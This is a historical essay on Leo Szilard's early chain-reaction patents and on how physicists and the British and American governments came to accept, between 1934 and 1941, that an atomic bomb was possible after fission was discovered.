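The patent examiner did not follow Szilard's argument. Bowstead (1935), the draughtsman who handled Szilard's papers, passed on a list of queries, including what "triplogen" was and how a very large number of particles could emerge from a surface where their density was zero. The second question was sensible, but the outward flow depends on how steeply the density falls towards the surface, so it can be large even where the density is zero. In fact the density does not quite reach zero at the surface, which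 is why Szilard's equation gives too large a mass.

Szilard stated the principle of critical size in 1934 and connected it with an explosion, as Dannen says, and Wellerstein's summary is too dismissive. But a bomb also needs a way to bring the material together quickly and a reaction fast enough to outpace the material's expansion. Wellerstein notes that Szilard was thinking largely of induced radioactivity, in which nuclei may take minutes or hours to decay. A chain reaction that depended on those decays would melt its container long before it could release enough energy to destroy a city.

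### An answer to Rutherford that did not need a chain

The draft contains a different proposal that Szilard put into a separate, open patent. Rutherford's protons failed because they lost their energy to electrons. Szilard suggested heating a small space filled with heavy hydrogen, or a compound of lithium and hydrogen, by discharging a bank of condensers through it for a fraction of a second. If everything in the space was hot enough, he wrote, the electrons would keep returning energy to the nuclei, and the collisions would continue.

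Dannen calls this nuclear fusion and says Szilard had it exactly right. Wellerstein doubts that Szilard meant anything different from the other collisions he described. The draft shows that Dannen is right, because it includes the return of energy from hot electrons, which separates fusion in a hot gas from firing a beam at a cold target. Szilard had no way to reach the required temperature of tens of millions of degrees or more, and he mainly wanted this scheme to produce neutrons. Still, here he had found a real gap in Rutherford's argument without inventing any particles.

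### Beryllium and indium

Szilard decided that the reasonable course was to test all 92 elements in turn. He found the prospect boring, so he planned to have some apparatus built and hire somebody else to do it. He thought £2,000 would be enough. Chaim Weizmann, the chemist and Zionist leader, asked around, and Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist in Manchester, told him that the experiment ought to be done. Weizmann tried to raise the £2,000 but could not.

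Szilard began by testing the elements he thought most likely to sustain a chain reaction. In the summer of 1934 St Bartholomew's Hospital let him use its radium, which the doctors needed little at that time of year, on condition that he worked with a member of its staff, T. A. Chalmers. They found that gamma rays from radium knock neutrons out of beryllium. Szilard and six colleagues then varied the voltage of an X-ray tube to see how much energy this took, and found that it took more than 1.5 million electron volts but well under 2 million. An unstable nucleus should have needed none. The result helped persuade the physicist Hans Bethe to revise the mass of helium, and the new mass implied that beryllium, Szilard's best guess, was stable.

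His other hope was indium, a soft metal with two natural isotopes. If each isotope only captured a neutron, there should have been two new radioactive substances, each with its own half-life, but Szilard and Chalmers found three half-lives. One possible explanation was that neutrons were knocking more neutrons out of indium, as a chain reaction required. In 1938, Szilard spent two weeks at the cyclotron in Rochester, New York, and found that the extra half-life came from ordinary indium-115 nuclei releasing excess energy after the bombardment had left them in an excited state. Indium released no extra neutrons.

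Szilard recalled in reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, "At that point I abandoned the idea of a chain reaction." On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann submitted their paper on uranium and barium the next day. Szilard heard about their result in January from Eugene Wigner, a fellow Hungarian physicist at Princeton, and on 26 January he sent a telegram cancelling his letter.

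Szilard had never tested uranium. Dannen considers this his real mistake and blames it on respect for his colleagues. Fermi's group, and later Hahn and Meitner, had studied uranium closely and reported that it turned into heavier elements, so Szilard took their word for it. He already had most of what he needed to test it himself. The neutrons that radium knocks out of beryllium are slow, while those from fission are fast, so an experimenter can tell them apart. In March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn used such a source, with a rented gram of radium and a detector that Zinn had built, and saw the fast neutrons from uranium in one afternoon. This kind of source dated from 1934, though the hospital's was weaker.

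### Landau, Noddack and Joliot

If Peierls remembered correctly, Lev Landau made a remark about secondary neutrons in 1934 that was Szilard's idea without the double neutrons. Landau seems not to have pursued it.

Ida Noddack suggested the idea that Szilard lacked, that a uranium nucleus could break into several large pieces. In 1934 Fermi had shown that one of the radioactive products from uranium was not any element between atomic numbers 86 and 92, and concluded that it must lie beyond uranium. Noddack pointed out that he had not ruled out much lighter elements, which would appear if the nucleus had broken up in this way. Her logic was sound, but she did not test the suggestion experimentally and had no explanation of how such a breakup could happen.

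Pearson gives several reasons why Noddack's paper received little attention. She and her husband had discovered rhenium, but they had also wrongly claimed to have discovered element 43, and Emilio Segrè, who worked with Fermi, thought this mistake had made people suspicious of her. She also published in a chemical journal that few physicists read. Szilard did not know of the paper, and Pearson is sure he would have followed it up if he had.

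The best excuse for ignoring Ida Noddack's suggestion that uranium might split was theoretical. In 1928 George Gamow had explained how an alpha particle escapes through the electrical barrier around a nucleus, and his theory worked very well. It implies that a uranium nucleus struck by a slow neutron is 10⁻⁴⁵³ times as likely to split into equal halves as to release an alpha particle. The calculation was correct for a fragment that already exists inside the nucleus and has to get out, but it does not apply to a nucleus that stretches and pinches in two, a process nobody had thought of.

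Frédéric Joliot spoke about chain reactions more publicly than any of them, in his Nobel lecture of December 1935. He worried that explosive transmutations might spread to every element on the planet, and recalled that astronomers sometimes see a faint star flare up. Joliot was right to expect a chain, but he didn't name an element or a particle to carry it. His fear for the planet was unfounded because, as Millikan had said, most elements have little or no energy to release by breaking up.

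Together, these ideas make a fairly complete case. Noddack suggested that a nucleus could split, Landau and Szilard that neutrons could carry a reaction on, and Szilard that the reaction would need a critical size. The energy released could be calculated from the masses of the nuclei. According to Pearson, Werner Heisenberg had worked out the general pattern by 1933, and from it a physicist could have seen that a split uranium nucleus would release a great deal of energy and some free neutrons.

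Yet the energy was a weaker clue than it looks now. Splitting a lead or gold nucleus in half would also release more than a hundred million electron volts, but neither metal explodes. Physicists couldn't tell from the energy alone whether a nucleus would split, and Gamow's theory predicted that it would not. So nobody had a reason to calculate the energy for uranium in particular unless they already took Noddack seriously.

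Experiments nearly corrected the theory. Fermi's group put uranium in a detector to look for alpha particles, but wrapped it in aluminium foil to block the weaker ones that uranium emits naturally. The foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the huge pulses that fragments produce and blamed their electronics. In 1936 Strassmann thought he had found barium in irradiated uranium, but Meitner told him to throw the result away.

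Szilard's patent was also secret, so Noddack, Joliot and Landau could not have read it. His letter to Fermi in March 1936 was about what to do with the profits from patents. Fermi's group had given up its work on uranium the year before, without learning that it had split uranium atoms.

### Visionary or crank?

Wellerstein thinks people were not wrong to dismiss Szilard as something of a crank before the discovery of fission. Szilard had no evidence that any element behaved as he needed, several of his reactions depended on imaginary particles, and the device in the patent would not have worked. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Katja Grace that Szilard was "half-crank and half-visionary". He thinks the patents mattered mainly because they kept Szilard thinking about the problem, so that Szilard knew what to look for in January 1939.

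The British government took a similar view of the secret patent, even with hindsight. Perrin (1949), an official in the Ministry of Supply's atomic energy division, told Szilard that the patent seemed to rest on isotopes for which there was still no evidence, and that it would be legally invalid.

The summary of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William Lanouette's Interview* takes the more usual view. It credits Szilard with the theoretical discovery of both the chain reaction and critical mass, and attributes his obscurity partly to his being too far ahead of his time. Dannen argues for something similar in more detail. He says Rutherford himself had suggested double neutrons in 1920, so the idea had a serious scientific source. Good patents are also written as broadly as possible to leave rivals no loopholes, so some of what looks like confusion may be ordinary drafting.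 Dannen's best point is that the sceptics had not read the applications, so they cannot have rejected Szilard because of the errors in them; they rejected him because they did not believe in atomic energy. Henry Tizard, a scientific adviser to the British government, reportedly asked, "Do you really think that the universe was made in this way?"

Wellerstein replied that Dannen was picking the correct parts out of many wrong ones because he knew how the story ended. This criticism is fair for Szilard's mention of uranium. It is less fair for beryllium, where Szilard reasoned correctly from published figures that were wrong, or for critical size, where both his reasoning and his conclusion were correct.

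Wellerstein seems to me right on the main question, that in 1934 there was no good reason to believe a chain reaction was possible. But Szilard was asking Weizmann for £2,000 to find out, through a search that would have reached uranium if it had covered the whole list. A physicist could think success unlikely and still consider that a reasonable price, as Polanyi apparently did. Szilard never got the money, and Hargittai reports that he was later glad not to have made the search in Britain, because success there might have given Germany the bomb first.

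## What did governments do when they were told?

While Szilard was looking for £2,000 to test the elements, he was also trying to persuade the British government to keep his idea secret. The surviving record shows only two people who raised the subject privately with officials, as a matter of defence, before 1939, and both went to the British. Rutherford did so in a conversation around 1930, and Szilard in 1935 and 1936. Soddy had also lectured to the Royal Engineers in 1904, and any minister could have read Wells.

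### A word with Hankey

Maurice Hankey was secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, in which ministers and service chiefs planned for war. According to Badash and colleagues, Rutherford approached him at a Royal Society social event and suggested that experiments on transmutation might someday, somehow, matter to the country's defence. They find it hard to tell whether Rutherford was making conversation or had a hunch, but Hankey thought it was a hunch.

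The story comes from a 1961 book by Ronald Clark, who told Badash ten years later that Hankey had confirmed it. It therefore depends on Hankey's memory of a party some thirty years earlier, and after Hiroshima he had good reason to remember or embellish such a remark.

There is no sign that Hankey acted on Rutherford's warning, and it is hard to see what he could have done. Rutherford had not described a weapon or named a country that might be working on one, and he was publicly skeptical of the whole idea. But Hankey turned out to be a good person to warn, because in 1941 he chaired the panel that assessed the British report on how to build a bomb.

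### The War Office looks twice

Szilard wanted to keep his chain-reaction patent out of print, and the law offered one way to do it. Under Section 30 of the Patents and Designs Act of 1907, the inventor of an improvement in munitions could assign it to the War Office or the Admiralty. If the department certified that the public interest required secrecy, the Patent Office kept the papers in a sealed packet and published nothing. The inventor therefore needed a defence department to agree to own the invention.

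The War Office turned Szilard down. Claremont Haynes, the firm acting for him, then suggested that he explain his views in person, and on 27 September 1935 he went to the army's Research Department at Woolwich to see its Director of Radiological Research. On 8 October Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, replied that the department had considered Szilard's views carefully but still saw "no reason to keep the specification secret".

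The War Office gave Szilard a fair hearing, reopening a closed case and giving him time with a specialist. Coombes gave no reasons, but an expert could reasonably have concluded that there was nothing to hide, because the specification relied on a kind of neutron that nobody had ever detected. That conclusion was correct about the device, but it did not address Szilard's real worry, that somebody would find a better reaction.

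### A hundred to one

Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist who had helped Churchill with his essays, got a different answer from the Admiralty. He had become Szilard's employer in 1935 and, according to *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, knew about the chain-reaction idea long before fission was discovered. Lindemann wrote to the Admiralty's director of scientific research that he was less optimistic than Szilard about the invention. But he added that Szilard was a very good physicist, and that even if the odds were a hundred to one against, it might be worth keeping the invention secret, since this would cost the government nothing.

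*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that Szilard told the government there was a small but real possibility of making explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The Admiralty took the patent, and the Patent Office accepted and sealed it in March 1936.

Lindemann's argument can be put in a line. If *p* is the chance that an invention works, *H* the harm that secrecy would prevent and *c* the cost of secrecy, then secrecy is worthwhile when

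*pH* > *c*

When *c* is close to zero, almost any *p* is enough to justify keeping a document secret, so officials could accept the argument without deciding whether Szilard was right. The same argument would have worked for nearly any inventor with a frightening idea and a professor to vouch for him.

The argument also assumed *H*. Sealing one patent could not keep the idea secret, and Joliot had talked about explosive chain reactions in his Nobel lecture only three months before the Patent Office sealed it.

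Nobody seems to have applied the same reasoning to the experiment. At odds of a hundred to one, spending £2,000 on the search was as good value as paying £200,000 for a certain result, and a new battleship cost more than £7 million. On Lindemann's own odds, the Admiralty had a case for funding the search. But there is no sign that he or Szilard asked it to, and it did no experiments of its own.

In December 1938, Szilard wrote to the Director of Navy Contracts to withdraw the patent. It was still secret in 1949, when Perrin told Szilard that neither his ministry nor the Admiralty objected to releasing it, but that they were first checking with the United States Atomic Energy Commission.

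### What did Szilard want from secrecy?

Historians disagree about why Szilard sought a secret patent. Weart sees it as an attempt at control, because patenting was the only way a scientist could then restrict the use of his work. Wellerstein, in his interview with Grace, suggests that Szilard mainly wanted attention. Requesting a secret patent meant that security and technical staff would have to examine the idea closely, and Wellerstein thinks Szilard hoped they would then pay for research. He also doubts that Szilard was as worried about Germany in 1934 as in 1939.

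The best evidence is in the letters of Cockcroft and Szilard (1936), written nine years before Hiroshima could affect Szilard's memory. They mostly support Weart. Szilard told Cockcroft that he had "somewhat foolishly" thought of giving the patents to the Cavendish Laboratory, and that he turned to the government only after a talk with the physicist Mark Oliphant convinced him this was not feasible. Since he considered a university laboratory first, official funding was probably not his main aim. He had also made it clear to the department that he wanted no payment. He considered any mention of multiple neutrons in a patent "either misleading or dangerous", depending on whether such particles existed, and had taken care to keep the patents that mentioned them unpublished.

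The letters also show that Szilard offered the government his other patent, on making radioactive elements with neutrons. The department refused it, so it was published under his name. This contradicts Wellerstein's impression, on Restricted Data, that Szilard did not try to keep that patent secret. Wellerstein had inferred from this that Szilard thought it was a different sort of thing.

Besides concealment, Szilard wanted patents to give scientists with no financial interest some influence over a "politically dangerous development". He suggested that Chadwick, Cockcroft, Joliot and Fermi decide what to do with his patents, and described himself to Rutherford as "a sort of self-appointed trustee". A patent lets its owner sue a competitor, but it would not have stopped the British government or a foreign one from building a weapon.

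The same letters show how weak his case still was. In May 1936 Szilard told Cockcroft that everything depended on heavy neutrons. If they did not exist, the industrial uses of nuclear physics would be very limited and no physicist need bother with such patents. No stable heavy neutron exists, so by this test there was no reason for alarm. Szilard thought some of his unpublished experiments pointed to a neutron of mass four and found one implication "rather frightening", but added that he was quite likely taking an exaggerated view. He also told Rutherford that he was not convinced any important application was imminent.

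### Money and restraint

Szilard had begun looking for private money in March 1934, the month of his first patent application. He sent some pages of *The World Set Free* to Hugo Hirst, the founder of Britain's General Electric Company, but this brought in no money. Szilard admitted to Hirst that physicists had conclusive arguments against getting power from atoms at present, but said they might be missing the point.

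One reply that Szilard received about a patent application gave figures for the commercial objection. He would have to use several thousand kilowatts to produce an alpha-particle current of a million-millionth of an ampere. Such a current delivers a few millionths of a watt. Rutherford had made the same argument about wasted projectiles, and Szilard could not tell a backer how likely he was to find a way around it.

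Szilard's fellow physicists were no more helpful. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalled that he could not raise any enthusiasm in G. P. Thomson, a physicist at London University. When he asked Blackett for a lump of beryllium large enough to show whether it could sustain a chain reaction, Blackett replied that Szilard might do better in Russia. The metal was then very expensive and almost unobtainable.

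In 1935 Szilard also began asking physicists to hold back their results. He told one professor that his ideas could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first, and that the scientists in the field would need something like a conspiracy. He put a more careful version to Lindemann, in which physicists would share any results in the "dangerous zone" only with others working on the nucleus in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected to fail, because most people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

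Szilard was right about the response. Weart gives three reasons for it. The leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that a man who took out patents was after money, and believed that secrecy corrupts science because researchers find their mistakes through open criticism. The last objection was strong here, since colleagues could have caught Szilard's errors about beryllium and heavy neutrons. His complaint about timing is also weaker than it seems, because someone warning of a danger that did not exist could make the same complaint.

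Szilard kept to the rule, but nobody else followed it before 1939. In January 1936 Cockcroft invited him to speak about slow neutrons to the Kapitza Club, a discussion group of Cambridge physicists. In May Szilard was still apologising that he could not talk about the subject in public.

### Other governments

Blackett may have been half right about Russia. In a memoir published in 1970, George Gamow recalled giving a lecture in the Soviet Union in the early 1930s about nuclear reactions in stars. Afterwards Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik then responsible for industrial research, offered him the electricity of an entire industrial district for a few minutes one night a week, to send through a copper wire filled with lithium and hydrogen. Gamow declined, and later said the experiment certainly would not have worked.

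Gamow is the only source for this story, and he liked to entertain, so he may have embellished it. If it is true, Bukharin, a Soviet politician, was more willing to gamble on atomic energy than anyone in the British government. But he was interested in generating power, and nobody was warning him about a weapon.

For Germany, France, Italy and the United States there is no evidence that anyone gave the government even a private hint before 1939.

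### A forecast the government believed

The Committee of Imperial Defence was also responsible for estimating what bombers would do to British cities, and the government took large-scale action against this threat. German raids in the First World War had killed about 1,400 people in Britain and injured about 3,400, or 16 casualties per ton of bombs. Two daylight raids on London in 1917 had caused about 120 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff settled on an estimate of 50 casualties per ton, a third of them deaths, and calculated that a French attack on London would kill 1,700 people in the first day.

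By 1937 the enemy was Germany and the planners expected about 600 tons of bombs a day for sixty days. The rest was multiplication:

600 × 60 × 50 = 1,800,000 casualties

That meant 600,000 dead and 1.2 million injured. The public expected something similar. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, had told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through".

The government set up an air-raid department in 1935 and in 1937 made local councils draw up plans. During the Munich crisis of September 1938 it handed out about 38 million gas masks. By the outbreak of war, it had distributed well over a million steel garden shelters and sent local councils a million burial forms. In the first days of September 1939, about one and a half million people, mostly children and mothers, left the cities under the official scheme, and hospitals sent about 140,000 patients home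 to free their beds.

The heavy bombing began a year later and was nothing like as deadly as the planners had feared:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the first two months | 600,000 | about 13,000 (September and October 1940) |
| Deaths per ton of bombs | about 17 | between 1 and 2 (London, 1940–41) |
| Psychiatric casualties | 3 to 4 million in six months | no such wave |
| Poison gas | expected | never used |

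About 60,000 civilians in Britain died from enemy attack in the whole war. Planners had forecast ten times as many deaths in two months of bombing. The government's shelters and evacuation saved lives, which explains part of the gap, but they cannot account for a factor of more than forty. The planners had relied on a few raids that caught people in the open, and had assumed that the German air force could drop far more bombs day after day than it actually could. Allied bombing did later kill hundreds of thousands of people in Germany and Japan, using air forces much larger than any that existed in 1937.

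The exaggeration did harm. Most of the evacuees had gone home by early 1940, before the bombing began, and patients who needed treatment had lost their hospital beds. Fear of a sudden devastating attack also weighed on ministers at Munich, when they agreed to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia.

So accuracy does not explain why the government acted on one warning and not the other. Szilard's "very many thousand times" fairly described the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. But bombers had already killed people in London, and anyone could estimate future casualties from the number of German aircraft. Departments could also act on the air-raid forecast. The Ministry of Health needed beds and the Home Office needed shelters, and both would be useful even if the true figure was a tenth of the estimate. Even a minister who fully believed Szilard could only have ordered an experiment.

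British officials did fund speculative physics when someone could show them a result. On 26 February 1935, seven months before Szilard went to Woolwich, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins used radio equipment in a van near the BBC's transmitter at Daventry to detect echoes from a bomber about eight miles away. The Air Ministry began funding radar within weeks. Szilard had a calculation of how large the explosive would have to be, but he could not tell the War Office what to make it from.

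## How fast did opinion change once fission was found?

Within days or weeks of hearing the news from Berlin, most nuclear physicists accepted that uranium atoms could split. By spring 1939, newspapers were printing guesses about how much of New York a uranium bomb would destroy. It took two more years for a government committee to conclude that a bomb could be built in time for the war.

### From barium to bombs

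Hahn and Strassmann had been trying to identify products of uranium that they took for radium. To extract traces of radium, chemists added barium, which is so similar chemically that the two come out of solution together, and then separated them by repeated crystallisation. In December 1938 the radioactivity stayed with the barium, which implied that the supposed radium was itself barium. Hahn and Strassmann trusted their chemistry, but according to Badash and colleagues, they called this conclusion "a drastic step which goes against all previous experience in nuclear physics" and allowed that a series of coincidences might have misled them.

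Meitner and Frisch's explanation removed most of this hesitation. When Frisch described it to Niels Bohr in Copenhagen on 3 January 1939, Bohr exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Three years earlier he had said that the more physicists learned, the more remote useful nuclear energy seemed. He left for the United States four days later, planning to say nothing until Meitner and Frisch had published, but the news got out at a meeting in Princeton on 16 January.

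At Columbia University, John Dunning and two colleagues detected the fragments on the night of 25 January, unaware that Frisch had already done so. Dunning's notebook is better evidence than memoirs because he wrote it at the time. That night he wrote, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he added that secondary neutrons, if there were any, might make the reaction self-perpetuating, an idea he said he had been considering since 1932–35. On 27 January he recorded that the group had agreed to keep the matter "rigorously quiet" because of what it might mean internationally. But Bohr and Enrico Fermi, who had recently moved to Columbia, had already announced fission at a conference in Washington on 26 January.

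In California, the physicist Luis Alvarez read about fission in the *San Francisco Chronicle* while having his hair cut, and rushed out before the barber had finished. He told the theorist Robert Oppenheimer, who argued that it was impossible because of the energy barrier around the nucleus. Gamow's theory had seemed to rule out Ida Noddack's suggestion in much the same way. A few hours later Alvarez showed Oppenheimer the pulses from fission on an oscilloscope. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs. In February he wrote to a colleague that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride, a compound of uranium and heavy hydrogen, "might very well blow itself to hell".

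Oppenheimer changed his mind so quickly because fission was easy to check. Physicists with a neutron source, some uranium and an amplifier could observe it in an afternoon once they knew what the huge pulses meant. Szilard, by contrast, had been asking people since 1934 to take his warnings on trust.

The newspapers were slower to mention explosives. Washington's *Evening Star* put fission on its front page on 28 January but said it had no present significance as a power source. A *New York Times* editorial suggested that Rutherford and Millikan might have been wrong after all. The first printed link between fission and explosives that Badash and colleagues found appeared on 11 February in *Science News Letter*, which advised readers to discount prophecies that the world might be "blown to bits".

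Within three months of the news of fission, warnings of atomic weapons had moved from novels to the news pages. At the end of April, physicists argued about the danger in front of reporters at the American Physical Society's meeting in Washington. Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could destroy the neighbourhood of a laboratory for many miles. Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed that a large enough lump would tear a big hole in the landscape, but called the idea of blowing up the world "eyewash". A week later William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 would blow a hole a hundred miles across. This was an exaggeration, as no nuclear weapon built since could do it.

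### New reasons for doubt

Rutherford's objection had been that bombardment uses more energy than it releases. Fission did not answer it, because a neutron source still cost far more energy than the fissions it caused gave back. Physicists had to settle several further questions, and a reasonable sceptic could retreat from one to the next:

| Question | Who answered it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Does fission release neutrons? | Joliot's group in Paris; Szilard, Fermi and their colleagues in New York | March–April 1939 |
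| Which isotope do slow neutrons split? | Bohr by argument; Alfred Nier and Dunning's group by experiment | February 1939; early 1940 |
| How much uranium-235 would a bomb need? | Frisch and Peierls, roughly | March 1940 |
| Could industry produce it during the war? | A British committee | July 1941 |

Frisch had not thought about neutrons. When Christian Møller, a colleague in Copenhagen, suggested a chain reaction, Frisch replied that the existence of uranium deposits showed there were too few neutrons to sustain one. His reply repeated Rutherford's argument about the ancient planet and had the same weakness.

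Fermi had considered that fission might release neutrons, but he thought little would come of it. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he asked Isidor Rabi, Fermi's colleague at Columbia, to urge Fermi to keep the possibility of a chain reaction secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was only a "remote possibility" that fission would release neutrons and cause a chain reaction. Rabi pressed him, and he put the chance at ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

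Fermi's estimate of one in ten looks low. Szilard had reasoned that the fragments must emit some of their surplus neutrons. But Fermi had reason to be cautious, since a nucleus can also turn surplus neutrons into protons, one at a time. Rabi was right in either case, because with a war likely, even a one in ten chance made the experiment worth doing.

Szilard and Zinn saw the neutrons on 3 March. Over the next few weeks, measurements in Paris and New York gave averages between 2 and 3.5 neutrons per fission; the correct figure is about 2.5. A chain reaction could keep going with about seventy per cent of the neutrons lost if each fission released 3.5, but with only half lost if it released 2. The measurements therefore left it unclear how difficult a chain reaction would be to achieve, but it was now hard to call one impossible.

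Bohr had a better reason to doubt that a bomb could be built. In February he argued that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. On 16 April he discussed whether a bomb was possible with Eugene Wigner, John Wheeler and others at Princeton, and concluded that nobody could separate enough of the rare isotope: "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

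This was a good argument, and Bohr was right that no laboratory could do the work, but he overestimated how much of a large country's resources it would take. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the American project employed about a thousandth of the population at its peak. Bohr also assumed that a bomb would need a great deal of uranium-235, though nobody had yet worked out how much.

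In Britain, the physicist G. P. Thomson, whom Szilard had failed to interest a few years earlier, read the Paris group's neutron count in *Nature* on 22 April and went to the government. Thomson and Lawrence Bragg, Rutherford's successor at Cambridge, thought a power source was about as likely as not and an explosive much less likely. Four days later the minister for the co-ordination of defence asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure Belgium's uranium. Thomson had a published measurement and a specific material for officials to buy, whereas Szilard had spent two years getting one patent sealed.

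Interest faded as war approached. Henry Tizard thought a bomb could not be made. In August 1939 Lindemann, who usually disagreed with Tizard, had Churchill write to the Secretary of State for Air with the same advice. Churchill's main worry in the letter was that Germany would use rumours of a secret explosive to frighten Britain into another surrender like Munich. He said there was no danger of large-scale results for several years, because someone would first have to extract the rare part of the uranium, and because a large mass would blow itself apart with a mild explosion before the reaction had gone far.

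Most of Churchill's letter was sound, though it has been mocked. The first atomic bomb exploded just under six years later, and Attlee and Churchill (1945), in *Statement by Prime Minister Attlee and Former Prime Minister Churchill*, recalled that few scientists in 1939 would have ventured to predict one by 1945. Churchill's point about a mild explosion was also correct for a bomb that used slow neutrons, the kind most physicists had in mind. A slowed neutron travels about two kilometres a second and a fast one about twenty thousand, so in a slow-neutron bomb the heat would push the uranium apart long before the reaction had doubled eighty times. Lindemann had known about Szilard's chain reaction since the mid-1930s, but this had not made him more inclined to believe in a bomb.

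### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard wrote to a banker friend, Lewis Strauss, on 25 January that fission had revived his hopes and fears of 1934 and 1935. Before anyone had looked for neutrons from fission, he wanted physicists in Britain, France and America to keep quiet about them. But he spent a week or more in bed with a fever, and in the meantime Fermi raised the possibility of such neutrons in Washington. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

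After the experiments in March, Szilard's group and Fermi's each sent a paper to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold it. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, wanted to suppress the results. Fermi wanted to publish, but agreed to go along with the majority. Badash and colleagues list Bohr, Cockcroft, Blackett and the journal's editor among those who had accepted the plan to withhold publication. Then the two groups learned that Joliot's group had sent its results to *Nature*, which printed them on 18 March.

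Fermi said there was now no point in holding back. Szilard argued that Joliot would have to change his mind, because the Americans would know his results and he would not know theirs. After a few weeks George Pegram, the head of the Columbia department, decided in favor of publishing, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results and concluded that they were common knowledge, but Szilard himself had told the man and sworn him to secrecy.

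The second French paper had much the effect Szilard had feared. On 24 April, two days after it appeared, the Hamburg chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. Another group of physicists had approached the education ministry about a reactor, and on 29 April officials met and decided to obtain all the uranium in Germany. They soon banned exports of uranium compounds. When the war began, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted solely to fission.

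Still, Joliot's silence would probably have gained months at most, because so many other physicists could work out the secret for themselves. Szilard and Zinn had needed one afternoon to see the neutrons, with equipment that other laboratories had or could borrow. Ord finds that Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction independently, within about a week. In June, Siegfried Flügge, a physicist at Hahn's institute in Berlin, published a paper explaining that a large enough mass of uranium should explode with exceptional violence.

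Secrecy was more likely to work for results that were hard to reproduce. In spring 1940 Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons, which determined whether a reactor could be built from graphite and natural uranium. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd, but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi gave way. The following winter Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite that was probably impure and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project then relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Some German scientists suspected the impurity, so the missing American figure may not have been decisive, but they would have learned from it that pure graphite was worth the trouble.

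### How little would be enough?

Otto Frisch was in Birmingham when the war started and could not safely return to Copenhagen. According to Farmelo, the radar work a few feet away was too secret for him and Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany, to join, but they were free to think about nuclear physics. In March 1940 Frisch asked what would happen if someone had a quantity of pure uranium-235.

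Peierls had worked out a formula for critical mass the year before. He had hesitated to publish it, and did so only after satisfying himself that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to sustain a chain reaction. He and Frisch now applied it to uranium-235 and fast neutrons, and got about a pound instead of the true 52 kilograms. Their guess for how readily fast neutrons split the nucleus was too high, so they calculated a ball with a radius of about 1.8 centimetres instead of about 8.7. Because mass increases with the cube of the radius, a nearly fivefold error in the radius became a more than hundredfold error in the mass.

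The error probably helped the project. To people who had been thinking in tons, separating a pound of uranium-235 seemed a job for a single factory. The true figure might have discouraged them, though it was still far below a ton. Frisch and Peierls also explained, in language a civil servant could follow, how to fire two pieces of uranium together and what the explosion and radiation would do to a city. Farmelo quotes their warning that such a bomb would be practically irresistible. Mark Oliphant, the head of their department, took the memorandum to Tizard, and the government set up a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, under Thomson.

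Ord writes that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb made of uranium-235 for two years, until the British explained it. That may be true of the official programme, but Szilard had already raised the general idea in America in March 1939, when he told a colleague that a fast-neutron bomb would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it. He was right about fast neutrons but had not worked out how using pure uranium-235 would affect the bomb's weight.

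The committee's members began testing the memorandum's claims. Geoffrey Taylor, an authority on fluid motion, calculated the blast. Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb* reports his finding that a bomb containing ten kilograms of uranium would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT, but would produce a blast wave equal to that from only 300 to 500 tons, because the rest of the energy would remain as heat in the air. The energy figure assumed that a little over 0.5 per cent of the uranium would split. The Hiroshima bomb split a larger share of its uranium and contained over six times as much.

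In the final MAUD report of July 1941 (opening transcribed in Ptak 2008), the committee's members admitted that they had begun with more doubt than belief but had become convinced as they went on. They now thought that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would make a bomb equal to 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. With these figures and a cost estimate, the report turned a possibility into an engineering proposal. The date was about a year and a half too early, and the weapon turned out to be several times more powerful than they expected.

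Lindemann, now Lord Cherwell, changed his mind too. According to Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Nuclear Weapons*, he told Churchill in August 1941 that it would be unforgivable to let Germany get ahead. Two years after telling the Air Ministry not to worry, Churchill wrote to the Chiefs of Staff that he was "personally quite content with existing explosives" but that they must not stand in the way of improvement.

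### The Einstein letter

American physicists approached their government before the British did. In March 1939 Pegram told the Navy that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive, though he thought this unlikely. Fermi then gave a cautious talk to a group of officers and scientists. Szilard heard that one of the Navy's advisers had telephoned a colleague to ask whether Fermi was a Fascist. The Navy was less interested in explosives than in submarines that could stay under water indefinitely. It offered the Carnegie Institution in Washington $1,500 for research, and the institution declined the money but agreed to do the work.

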